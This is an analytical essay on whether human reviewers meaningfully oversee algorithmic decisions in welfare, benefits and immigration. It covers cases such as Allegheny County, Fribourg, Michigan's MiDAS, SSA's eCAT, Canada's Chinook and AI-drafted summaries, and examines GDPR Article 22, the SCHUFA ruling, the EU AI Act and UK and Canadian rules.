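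The county assigned some teams at random to use a new tool. The tool used 460 pieces of data from child welfare and public benefits records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A child with a score below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance of removal, compared with 35 percent for a child with a score of 20. The teams looked at the score only after they had read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a view.

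A high score changed the decision in only two cases. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because nobody could rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other case, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate (*p* = 0.72).

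Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless, since they had to choose between opening an investigation and closing the case. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They thought it gave too much weight to a family's past or to alcohol, and could not account for a recent divorce or help the family was already getting. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

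Some of this criticism was sound. The tool did not use the new report, so an injury the child had just suffered could not affect the score. But the caseworkers also misunderstood the tool, often assuming that a parent's criminal record had raised the score when the model did not include criminal records. They also never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. "If your decision is supported," one caseworker said, "you're good." If the team and the model had both underestimated the danger to a child, the score would only have made the team more confident.

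These teams were in a far better position to disagree than the Polish caseworkers. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, discussed it with colleagues, and formed their own opinion before seeing the score. They also had information that the model lacked. The tool gave them a number, not a recommended decision, so they had no recommendation to reject. Eiermann and colleagues saw no principled resistance to the technology, and the teams happily made a game of guessing the next score.

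The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It also has too few cases to detect a small effect. The tool probably had such an effect, since Eiermann and colleagues report that in a larger randomised trial in the same county, teams with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

Ignoring a score is useful only if the score is wrong, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether child welfare staff could tell when it was. For some calls about children, the county's tool had displayed a score based on wrongly calculated data. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff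 did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, which apparently made them doubt some of the wrong scores.

### How a prediction can change behaviour without an override

Software can influence officials even when it gives them no recommendation to accept or reject. The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested an algorithm that predicted how many days each newly registered person would take to find work. The aim was to identify people at risk of long unemployment early and give them more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed the results for 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

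Caseworkers first recorded their own estimate. The software then showed them its prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients. Each caseworker had clients in both groups, so differences between caseworkers could not explain the results.

A caseworker who learns of a prediction can combine it with the original estimate:

revised estimate = *λ* × own estimate + (1 − *λ*) × prediction

The weight *λ* (lambda) that caseworkers give their own estimate ranges from 0, if they simply adopt the algorithm's prediction, to 1, if they ignore it. If a caseworker expects someone to need 200 days and the algorithm predicts 80, a *λ* of 0.75 gives a revised estimate of 170 days. The right weight depends on whether the caseworker or the algorithm is more reliable, so deferring to the algorithm is sensible if it is much better than the caseworker.

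The algorithm had looked promising in its training data, but in the Fribourg trial it explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. The caseworkers' own estimates did better but still explained only 3.3 percent. Both underestimated how long people would be out of work, the caseworkers by 82 days on average and the algorithm by 65.

Caseworkers changed their estimates only a little in response to the predictions. This result is uncertain because they gave a second estimate for only 37 percent of the job seekers, and did so about three months later, when they had also seen how each person's search was going.

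Their behaviour did change, but in the opposite way from what was intended. Caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people who were predicted to find work within 90 days. These people then left unemployment faster and were willing to accept lower wages, although their pay in the new job was no lower. People predicted to be unemployed for a long time, for whom the canton had introduced the system, got no increase in meetings. The predictions had no clear effect on sanctions, places on training and employment programmes, or the number of applications caseworkers required.

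The change is not explained by a general preference among caseworkers for easy cases, which produce good results with little effort. Arni and Körtner tested this explanation with the clients whose predictions stayed hidden, and found that caseworkers did not meet more often with those they themselves expected to find work quickly.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers put more effort into people who were predicted to find work soon because they wanted to avoid blame for missing the prediction. Swiss employment offices are judged on how quickly people return to work, and supervisors discuss the results with their staff. Without a prediction, a caseworker whose client stays unemployed for six months can say that the case was difficult. That excuse sounds less convincing if the algorithm predicted 60 days. The effect was largest when caseworkers also expected a short search, which fits this explanation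 because they then had a realistic chance of meeting the prediction.

The experiment varied only whether caseworkers saw the prediction, not whether their supervisors could use it against them, so the explanation remains an inference. It is consistent with a Swiss survey that Arni and Körtner cite, in which 23 percent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the national performance index, and supervisors discussed the results more informally with another 57 percent.

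Blame may work differently when software recommends an action than when it predicts a result. Arni and Körtner cite research by Alex Albright on American bail decisions, which found that judges attract less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. A prediction gives an official no such protection and can become a standard to meet. In both situations, officials respond to how others will judge them as well as to the software's information about the case. Counting overrides in Fribourg would have missed this effect because there were none.

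### Error rates in Michigan

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud detection system, offers a rare comparison between decisions that software made alone and decisions that involved a person. The state later reviewed the findings of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018:

| | Findings of fraud | Share found to be wrong | Approximate number wrong |
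|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the cases with human involvement had been wrong as often as the fully automated ones, they would have included about 19,200 false findings instead of 9,900. At first glance, people prevented almost half of the errors.

The real effect could be smaller or larger, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Staff may have handled claims with stronger evidence of fraud, or more complicated claims in which mistakes were easier to make. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at the file. The table includes only findings of fraud, so it leaves out any people whom the software suspected but staff cleared, although clearing them was the most useful thing a reviewer could do.

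More than four in ten fraud findings were wrong even when a person was involved, so an agency that cited human review as a safeguard would have falsely reassured claimants. The figures are still evidence against fully automating fraud decisions, even if full automation is safer than partial automation for simpler decisions such as student grants.

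## How software shapes the reasons for a decision and the chance of appeal

Michigan learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong by reviewing them later. Most people who lose a benefit or a visa have to request a review themselves. The reviewer relies heavily on the record of the first decision, meaning the facts the agency collected and the reasons it gave. Software increasingly shapes that record also. It can set the questions an official answers, supply ready-made reasons for a refusal or summarise the file.

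### Disability claims in the United States

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. State agencies make the first decision on its behalf. For adults, examiners there follow five steps and stop as soon as one of them settles the claim:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, SSA refuses the claim.
2. Is the claimant's condition severe? If not, SSA refuses the claim.
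3. Does the condition match, or equal in severity, one on SSA's official list? If so, SSA accepts the claim.
4. Can the claimant still do a previous job? If so, SSA refuses the claim.
5. Can the claimant do any other work, given their age, education and experience? SSA accepts the claim only if the answer is no.

In December 2009 SSA announced the national rollout of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which took examiners through these steps on a series of screens with required fields. The answers determined what came next, so an examiner who entered that the claimant was working got questions about the work. At the end, eCAT produced a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which set out the analysis and the reasons for the result.

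In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the data scientist Eli Talbert (2026) argues that casework software can hide part of the law from the courts. If the regulations let an examiner reason through a claim in two ways but the screens have room for only one, the explanation of the decision will describe only that one and still look complete. A judge who reads it has no reason to ask about the other, and the claimant cannot challenge reasoning that nobody wrote down.

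Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using one of SSA's vocational rules to decide a claim, although the regulation stayed the same. The example is weaker than Talbert's argument, because the word "inadvertently" suggests that SSA was preventing a mistake. If so, the change kept examiners within the regulation and took away no lawful option.

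Talbert also describes eCAT as mandatory today, but SSA has replaced it. The agency's notice *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, which SSA archived in September 2024, includes a comment that eCAT no longer exists. Talbert's argument could still apply to eCAT's successor, DCPS, which also has a set "claims path", according to SSA's manual (2024).

Both systems also let examiners write in their own words. In eCAT, for instance, they could use a text box to explain how they had treated a claimant close to an age at which different rules apply. Examiners could therefore record unusual reasoning, though this took extra effort. SSA's notice describes one DCPS text box, for explaining a claimant's mental capacity for work, as optional.

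The appeal procedure is the strongest evidence against Talbert. A claimant who loses can usually ask the state agency to reconsider and then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. Under SSA's rules in *Hearing Before an Administrative Law Judge*, claimants can generally submit new evidence and question witnesses, and the judge decides on that fuller record. The judge can also raise new issues after notifying the parties. An argument missing from the first explanation can therefore still reach a court if the claimant appeals and someone thinks of it.

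### When standard reasons help

Evidence also suggests that eCAT made decisions easier to check. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) reports that users found it hard to miss a step. Experienced examiners struggled at first because they were not used to documenting so much.

A second report from the inspector general, *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), drew on 500 first decisions and 500 decisions from the hearings office. First decisions took longer with eCAT, but the hearings office processed appeals faster. The blog post *eCAT Works?* (2011) quotes further findings from the report. Among the first decisions, there were 11 instances in which examiners working without eCAT had failed to address a relevant policy. Among the hearings decisions, for which the inspector general tested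 only one policy, eCAT made no difference.

According to one comment in the quoted passages, judges were giving more weight to the state agencies' opinions because the reasoning was now set out. This helps claimants only if the reasoning is good. An earlier SSA study of one state agency found no significant change in the quality of decisions made with eCAT.

In one state, offices that had not been trained by SSA's eCAT team reported that most staff decided the claim first and then filled in the screens to match. The inspector general found that the resulting explanations did not always contain the whole rationale. A judge reading one would see five steps in order, even though the examiner had not followed them to reach the decision.

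Standard documents can also reveal a fault that would not be visible in a single file. SSA's policy was to ask a disability claimant's own doctor to carry out any extra medical examination. In *SSA Still Not Using eCAT Properly* (2014), a claimants' representative reports that clients' explanations repeatedly showed that examiners had not followed this policy. The representative could see the pattern because every explanation covered the same points, and because he or she knew the policy, which few claimants do.

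A standard statement is less useful when it only confirms that someone considered everything. SSA's instructions for children's claims, *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026), require a medical or other consultant to affirm this, but not to discuss each factor. A later reader of the file may be unable to tell whether the consultant rejected a factor or overlooked it.

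### Canadian refusals prepared with Chinook

SSA's tool prompted examiners for their reasons, but a Canadian tool called Chinook offers visa officers ready-made ones. Officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) have used it since 2018 for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* reports that the tool became publicly known through an official's affidavit in a lawsuit over a refused study permit. The applicant had argued that the reasons for her refusal read as contradictory, even inhuman.

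Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from IRCC's official case system in a form that officers can read more quickly. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC puts the efficiency gain at 18 to 30 percent. It stresses that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. However, one part of the tool gives officers pre-written reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant.

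Fatemah Mehrara challenged a refusal prepared this way. She was 38 and had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and explained in her study plan how it would help her build a profitable business. The officer doubted that she would go home afterwards. The officer thought that bringing her young son weakened her ties to Iran and that the course was not a logical next step in her career.

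In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court set aside the refusal. The officer had not explained why Mehrara would have less reason to return even though her husband was staying in Iran, or what was wrong with her detailed plan. The court did not blame Chinook for these failings.

Mehrara's lawyers had also asked the court to stop presuming that officers read all the evidence when they use Chinook. The judge declined, because an applicant can show that an officer ignored important evidence by pointing out that the reasons do not address it. This practical test worked for Mehrara, but an applicant cannot use it to catch an officer who barely looks at the file and picks a standard sentence that happens to fit.

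Other rulings have followed the same approach, as Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In *Haghshenas* (2023) the Federal Court held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether officials used artificial intelligence. In *Raja* (2023) it rejected a challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. In *Safarian* (2023) the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The court accepted that officers may use such phrases, but overturned the refusal because the reasons were illogical.

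It is hard for an applicant to prove that Chinook caused an error because IRCC deletes the material every day, including the officer's working notes and the spreadsheet the officer saw. IRCC says Chinook stores nothing to avoid creating another database of personal information. The court did not think the missing material mattered in Mehrara's case, since the mistake was obvious from the evidence and the reasons. But it warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly if the software has flagged an applicant as a risk.

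Mehrara won a new decision by a different officer, not a study permit. The judgment did not require IRCC to change Chinook or its list of reasons.

IRCC has since made refusals easier to challenge by sending the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter, according to *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Applicants can now compare the reasons with what they submitted, but the notes may not show how software sorted the application beforehand. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Yameena Ansari said that the records available to applicants have no simple entry for this sorting and that there is no formal way to challenge the classification itself.

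### Summaries and drafts written by language models

Chinook mostly rearranges information already in the case system, while a language model writes new sentences about a case, which can be false.

In 2026 IRCC refused a biomedical researcher permanent residence because her duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, work she had never done or mentioned in her application. The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI in the review. It also said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

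IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. The researcher's case shows that this rule gives little protection if they can use it to prepare an application for a decision. Her application was refused because of her supposed duties, so a false description of them was enough to determine the result, even if an officer made the formal decision.

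In a 2025 evaluation of two asylum pilots, Britain's Home Office found that a tool for summarising interviews saved an average of 23 minutes per case. A tool that searched and summarised information about applicants' home countries saved 37 minutes. About 9 percent of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Outside a pilot, a caseworker might have to read the transcripts to find the faulty summaries, which would use up much of the time saved.

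Nevada planned to use a language model in the appeal itself. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that the state had hired Google to build a system that would analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a ruling for a human referee to check. Officials hoped to cut the time needed to write some rulings from several hours to five minutes. A referee who has heard the witnesses can more easily notice a false statement than an official who has read only a summary, but five minutes leaves little time to look for one.

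Samir is an invented asylum seeker whose summary contains four mistakes:

| What Samir said in the interview | What the summary states | What someone who reads only the summary would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Men arrested him in March and again in May | He was arrested in March | Nothing |
| He thinks they were police, but they wore no uniforms | The police arrested him | Nothing |
| He has never been in the army | He served in the army | Nothing, unless another document contradicts it |
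| He left the country in June | He left in February | He seems to have left before his arrest |

The reader can notice only the last mistake, and may conclude that Samir is lying. The second mistake could also harm him later, because if he tells a judge that he does not know who the men were, he will appear to have changed his story.

References to the transcript would help a caseworker check the last three statements, but not find the missing arrest in May, because the summary has no sentence about it. To find an omission, someone has to read at least part of the original or ask Samir whether anything is missing. Agencies could therefore show applicants the summary before deciding their cases. The Canadian researcher, for example, would have recognised the wrong job immediately.

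A false citation is much easier to catch than a plausible but false sentence about what an applicant said in a long interview, because anyone can look up a citation, whether a person or a program produced it. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Canada's Federal Court faulted a decision to take away a man's refugee status because the adjudicator had relied on a citation that did not exist.

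### Following an objection through the agency

Someone who receives a wrong decision may need to know that software was involved before they can challenge it. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development automates some decisions about child support payments and unemployment benefit renewals. Its internal standard requires staff to tell people clearly when a decision was automated and to provide a visible way to challenge it.

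Australians get less information about automated decisions, as Carney explains. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law may require agencies to report that they automate decisions, but not how the systems work. People can request government documents, but they won't know what to ask for unless they already suspect that software was used. The government also rejected the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so it could again keep important details of a scheme hidden.

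The next task is to find out where the mistake came from. The Dutch woman whose employer overstated her income could not get the figure corrected at her benefits agency. A decision letter could help by naming the source of each important fact and the office that can correct it.

After that, the person has to reach someone with the power to change the result. New Zealand law requires a person to be available as an alternative when the ministry automates decisions about child support payments. Staff can replace an automated decision with one more favourable to the person affected. In Australia, people can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is free and informal in social security cases, but only after a review inside the agency. Carney concludes that reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes, but he doubts that everyone entitled to use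 them will manage to do so.

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer who represented Mehrara, told New Canadian Media that Canadian court challenges succeed because a person finally has to look at both the application and the refusal. In her view, this rarely happens properly at earlier stages. But going to court is expensive, and most applicants would be better off if an officer had read the file carefully the first time.

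### From one correction to the rule

Even a successful appeal may do nothing for other people with the same problem. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people. If 5 percent of them object and 80 percent of the objections succeed, the number corrected is:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 400

Only 500 people objected and 400 succeeded, which leaves 9,600 people with the wrong result. Better reviewers could help at most the 100 whose objections failed. If staff sorted the 400 successful objections by cause, they would see that one rule was responsible for all of them and could reopen the remaining cases.

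New Zealand's ministry could not do this sorting when someone asked it in August 2025 how many complaints it had received about automated decisions and what they concerned. It replied two months later, in *Official Information Act request* (2025), that it did not sort complaints by topic, and it refused this part of the request because staff would have to read every complaint. It had asked the teams involved in automation and found no complaints made directly to them, but could not be certain that there were none.

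The ministry does require checks for accuracy and bias before it automates a decision, and compliance reviews at least every three years. But its own teams carry out these reviews, and because complaints about automated decisions aren't labelled, the teams lack an easy source of evidence about what has gone wrong in practice. Complaints from people who don't know that software was involved won't mention it, but staff could add the label from the case record.

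Counting successful appeals is also not enough, because an agency can lose them and keep applying the same rule. Australia's benefits department went on averaging incomes after tribunals ruled against the method. Carney points out that governments often automate welfare to save money, so ministers and officials have an interest in keeping the savings when someone exposes a fault.

Carney considers a scheme with Robodebt's faults but a valid legal basis, such as one that relied on a serious mathematical error. People who appealed might still get their own decisions corrected, but opponents would lack the legal argument that finally stopped Robodebt for everyone. He doubts that the system in place before the recent reforms would have stopped such a scheme without a change of government. He thinks the reforms still do too little to prevent or correct errors that affect many people at once.

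## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Robodebt ended after lawyers concluded that averaging could not prove a debt under social security law. Under European data protection law, a challenge to an automated decision can instead depend on whether a person took part in it, even when the agency applied its benefit rules correctly.

### Why agencies keep a person in the process

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that this is a ban in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it.

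The ban has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public agencies will usually need the third. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions.

An agency that uses an exception must still tell people about the automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must also be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a person intervene.

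Article 22's ban does not apply if an official takes part in the decision, because the decision then no longer rests *solely* on automation. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. If one click on "accept" counted as taking part, nominal review would be enough to avoid the ban. Paying someone to approve results may be easier than asking parliament for a new law or explaining a secret formula to everyone it affects.

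### When a score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA ruling made this harder. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

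The Court of Justice had to check whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

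The court also wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation from either company. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. They might require the bank to explain it, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling also limits what a legislature can authorise. A law that permits fully automated decisions must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result. A parliament can therefore let software decide student grants, but students must still be able to have a person intervene.

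### A caseworker who nearly always agrees

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment broadly. It argues that even if bank staff were involved, the court was satisfied because they followed the scores in almost all their decisions. On that reading, a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation does not keep the decision outside Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how the banks behaved. A job description that allows officials to disagree would therefore not settle the matter.

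The court set no percentage, and the override rate would be the wrong figure to use anyway. The finding in the SCHUFA case was about what happened to people with low scores. Suppose software recommends granting 9,000 claims and refusing 1,000, and caseworkers override 400 recommendations in total:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Recommended refusals that caseworkers overrode | 400 | 10 |
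| Recommended grants that caseworkers overrode | 0 | 390 |
| Recommended refusals that became refusals | 60% | 99% |

The two offices have the same override rate but, unlike Office A, Office B almost always refuses a claim when the software recommends refusal. A claimant there could argue that the software had made the decision.

Office B would have a defence if its caseworkers had studied each file and reached the software's conclusion for their own reasons. The software would then not have determined the result, however often they agreed with it. To show this, the office would need some record of how its staff had reasoned, because a list of accepted recommendations would not show it.

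The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so it covered the last part of Poland's profiling of the unemployed. Marta, the invented claimant, could have pointed out that caseworkers rarely overrode a profile and that hers excluded her from training. Her employment office was in much the same position as the bank, because it relied on a result its staff could not explain and the ministry kept the formula secret. The ministry could have answered that caseworkers chose most of the answers behind each profile, whereas nobody at a bank helps to calculate a SCHUFA score. That objection is serious, but weaker where caseworkers merely recorded what a person said.

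Risk selection is harder to classify. In the Dutch childcare benefit system, a high risk score determined who had to send documents and, in some cases, wait months for money. Caseworkers did not cut the benefit in every selected case, so the score did not settle the final amount. The Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, to include acts that affect people in many ways. A poor family facing a long delay would have a good argument that selection alone affected them significantly.

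The EU may still change Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that a European Commission proposal would no longer frame it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the Commission wants to make automated decisions easier. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

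The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate the final text. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as a proposal. For now, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

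### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, but it does not exempt the software from the EU's AI Act. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

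The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit, and software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check, which is high-risk even though a person then investigates. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists four more high-risk uses in that field.

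But much of the automation in public agencies may fall outside these rules. The category for benefits does not mention tax assessments. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which could leave out systems like those for Dutch child benefit and income tax. The boundary is unclear because a list of AI technologies the EU added in 2026 includes expert systems.

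The Commission also exempts some supporting tools. It reasons that a system which only summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is not high-risk, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This assumes that case handlers will read the reports carefully, but people who have a summary are tempted to skip that reading. Someone who read only the summary of Samir's asylum interview would have noticed just one of the summary's four mistakes.

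These examples come from draft guidelines. The European Commission (2026) states in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026.

Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight involves. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier has to provide a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

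- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Suppliers can build some of these measures into the software and leave others to the agency. The agency also has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

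These duties address several of the faults in the Polish system, whose caseworkers could not see the formula and saw a warning when they tried to change a profile. But Article 14 mostly concerns what reviewers are able to do, and an official who understands automation bias may still have only five minutes for an interview. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, and Article 26 leaves agencies free to organise their own resources.

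The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the benefit and migration systems described here. A system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

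This transition favours old software, because a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a model before the deadline can go on selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. An agency could therefore install such a product in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still specifically requires reviewers to be competent.

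### Britain and Canada

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so the definition depends on the quality of the human review. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

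But British agencies now have less need to pass the test. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, removed the general ban on significant automated decisions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An agency can otherwise automate a decision if it has a lawful basis and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene.

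The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had already described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the previous law. It said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it up and consider other relevant factors as well as the data the system used. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

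This standard would be hard to meet with IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, because officials reportedly have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office might then have no record of why an official accepted a recommendation, even though it would need to defend that decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal agencies since 2019, covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. An agency first answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

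This avoids spending officials' time on decisions that do little harm and are easy to correct. Its weakness is that the agency fills in its own questionnaire, so the people who want to use the system also help determine whether it needs a human decision maker.

| | When the rules apply | What they require of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automation | Intervene when the affected person asks |
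| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system has a high-risk purpose, from December 2027 at the earliest | Understand, monitor and be able to override the system |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the affected person asks |
| Canadian directive | Software makes or supports an administrative decision | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels |

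### What an agency can prove

Together, these rules and the ICO's guidance suggest five conditions for meaningful review. Reviewers need authority to change the result, competence to judge it, enough time, and information beyond what the software shows them. Their work must also have a real effect on outcomes. The laws seldom mention time directly, but a reviewer without enough time cannot do what the laws require.

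An agency can meet each condition on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how organisations asked for evidence of oversight under Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Better evidence exists for every condition:

| Condition | Evidence on paper | Evidence from data |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that permits overrides | How often supervisors reverse an override |
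| Competence | A certificate of training | The share of deliberate errors that reviewers find in test files |
| Time | A policy without a time limit | Minutes spent on a case, compared with the time needed to read it |
| Information | Permission to open the full file | Which documents reviewers opened before deciding |
| Real effect | A signature | Whether fewer results are wrong after review than before it |

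If a log shows that a reviewer spent 20 seconds on a 40-page file, the reviewer cannot have read it properly. But having the file open for half an hour does not prove that the reviewer was paying attention. Test files measure attention better, provided reviewers cannot tell them from real ones.

The reviewers' effect on outcomes matters most, and an agency could measure it by independently re-deciding a random sample of cases. But none of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency can comply without knowing whether its human review works.

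### The case against relying on reviewers

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for nominal review, in which a person acts as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. Wagner compared self-driving cars, police searches based on airline passenger data and content moderation at Facebook, and found that people could be responsible for results they had little power to change. Wagner's criteria for genuine control are similar to the conditions in the law, and include time, qualifications, access to relevant information and the authority to change the decision.

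Ben Green (2022) doubts that better criteria would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight helps governments justify using flawed software. When something goes wrong, the frontline official takes the blame instead of those who chose or built the system.

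The Canadian researcher whose job duties an AI tool had invented received such an assurance in a sentence about an officer's verification. The sentence made the refusal look more reliable than it was and made an officer look responsible for the failure, although managers had decided to use the tool.

Green would keep people in decisions, but would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas today a claimant usually has to prove that a reviewer failed.

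### The case for keeping a human step

Poor review can still be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when a person was involved. Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, but this result doesn't support removing people from the process. Robodebt also became far more harmful once staff stopped checking earnings with employers.

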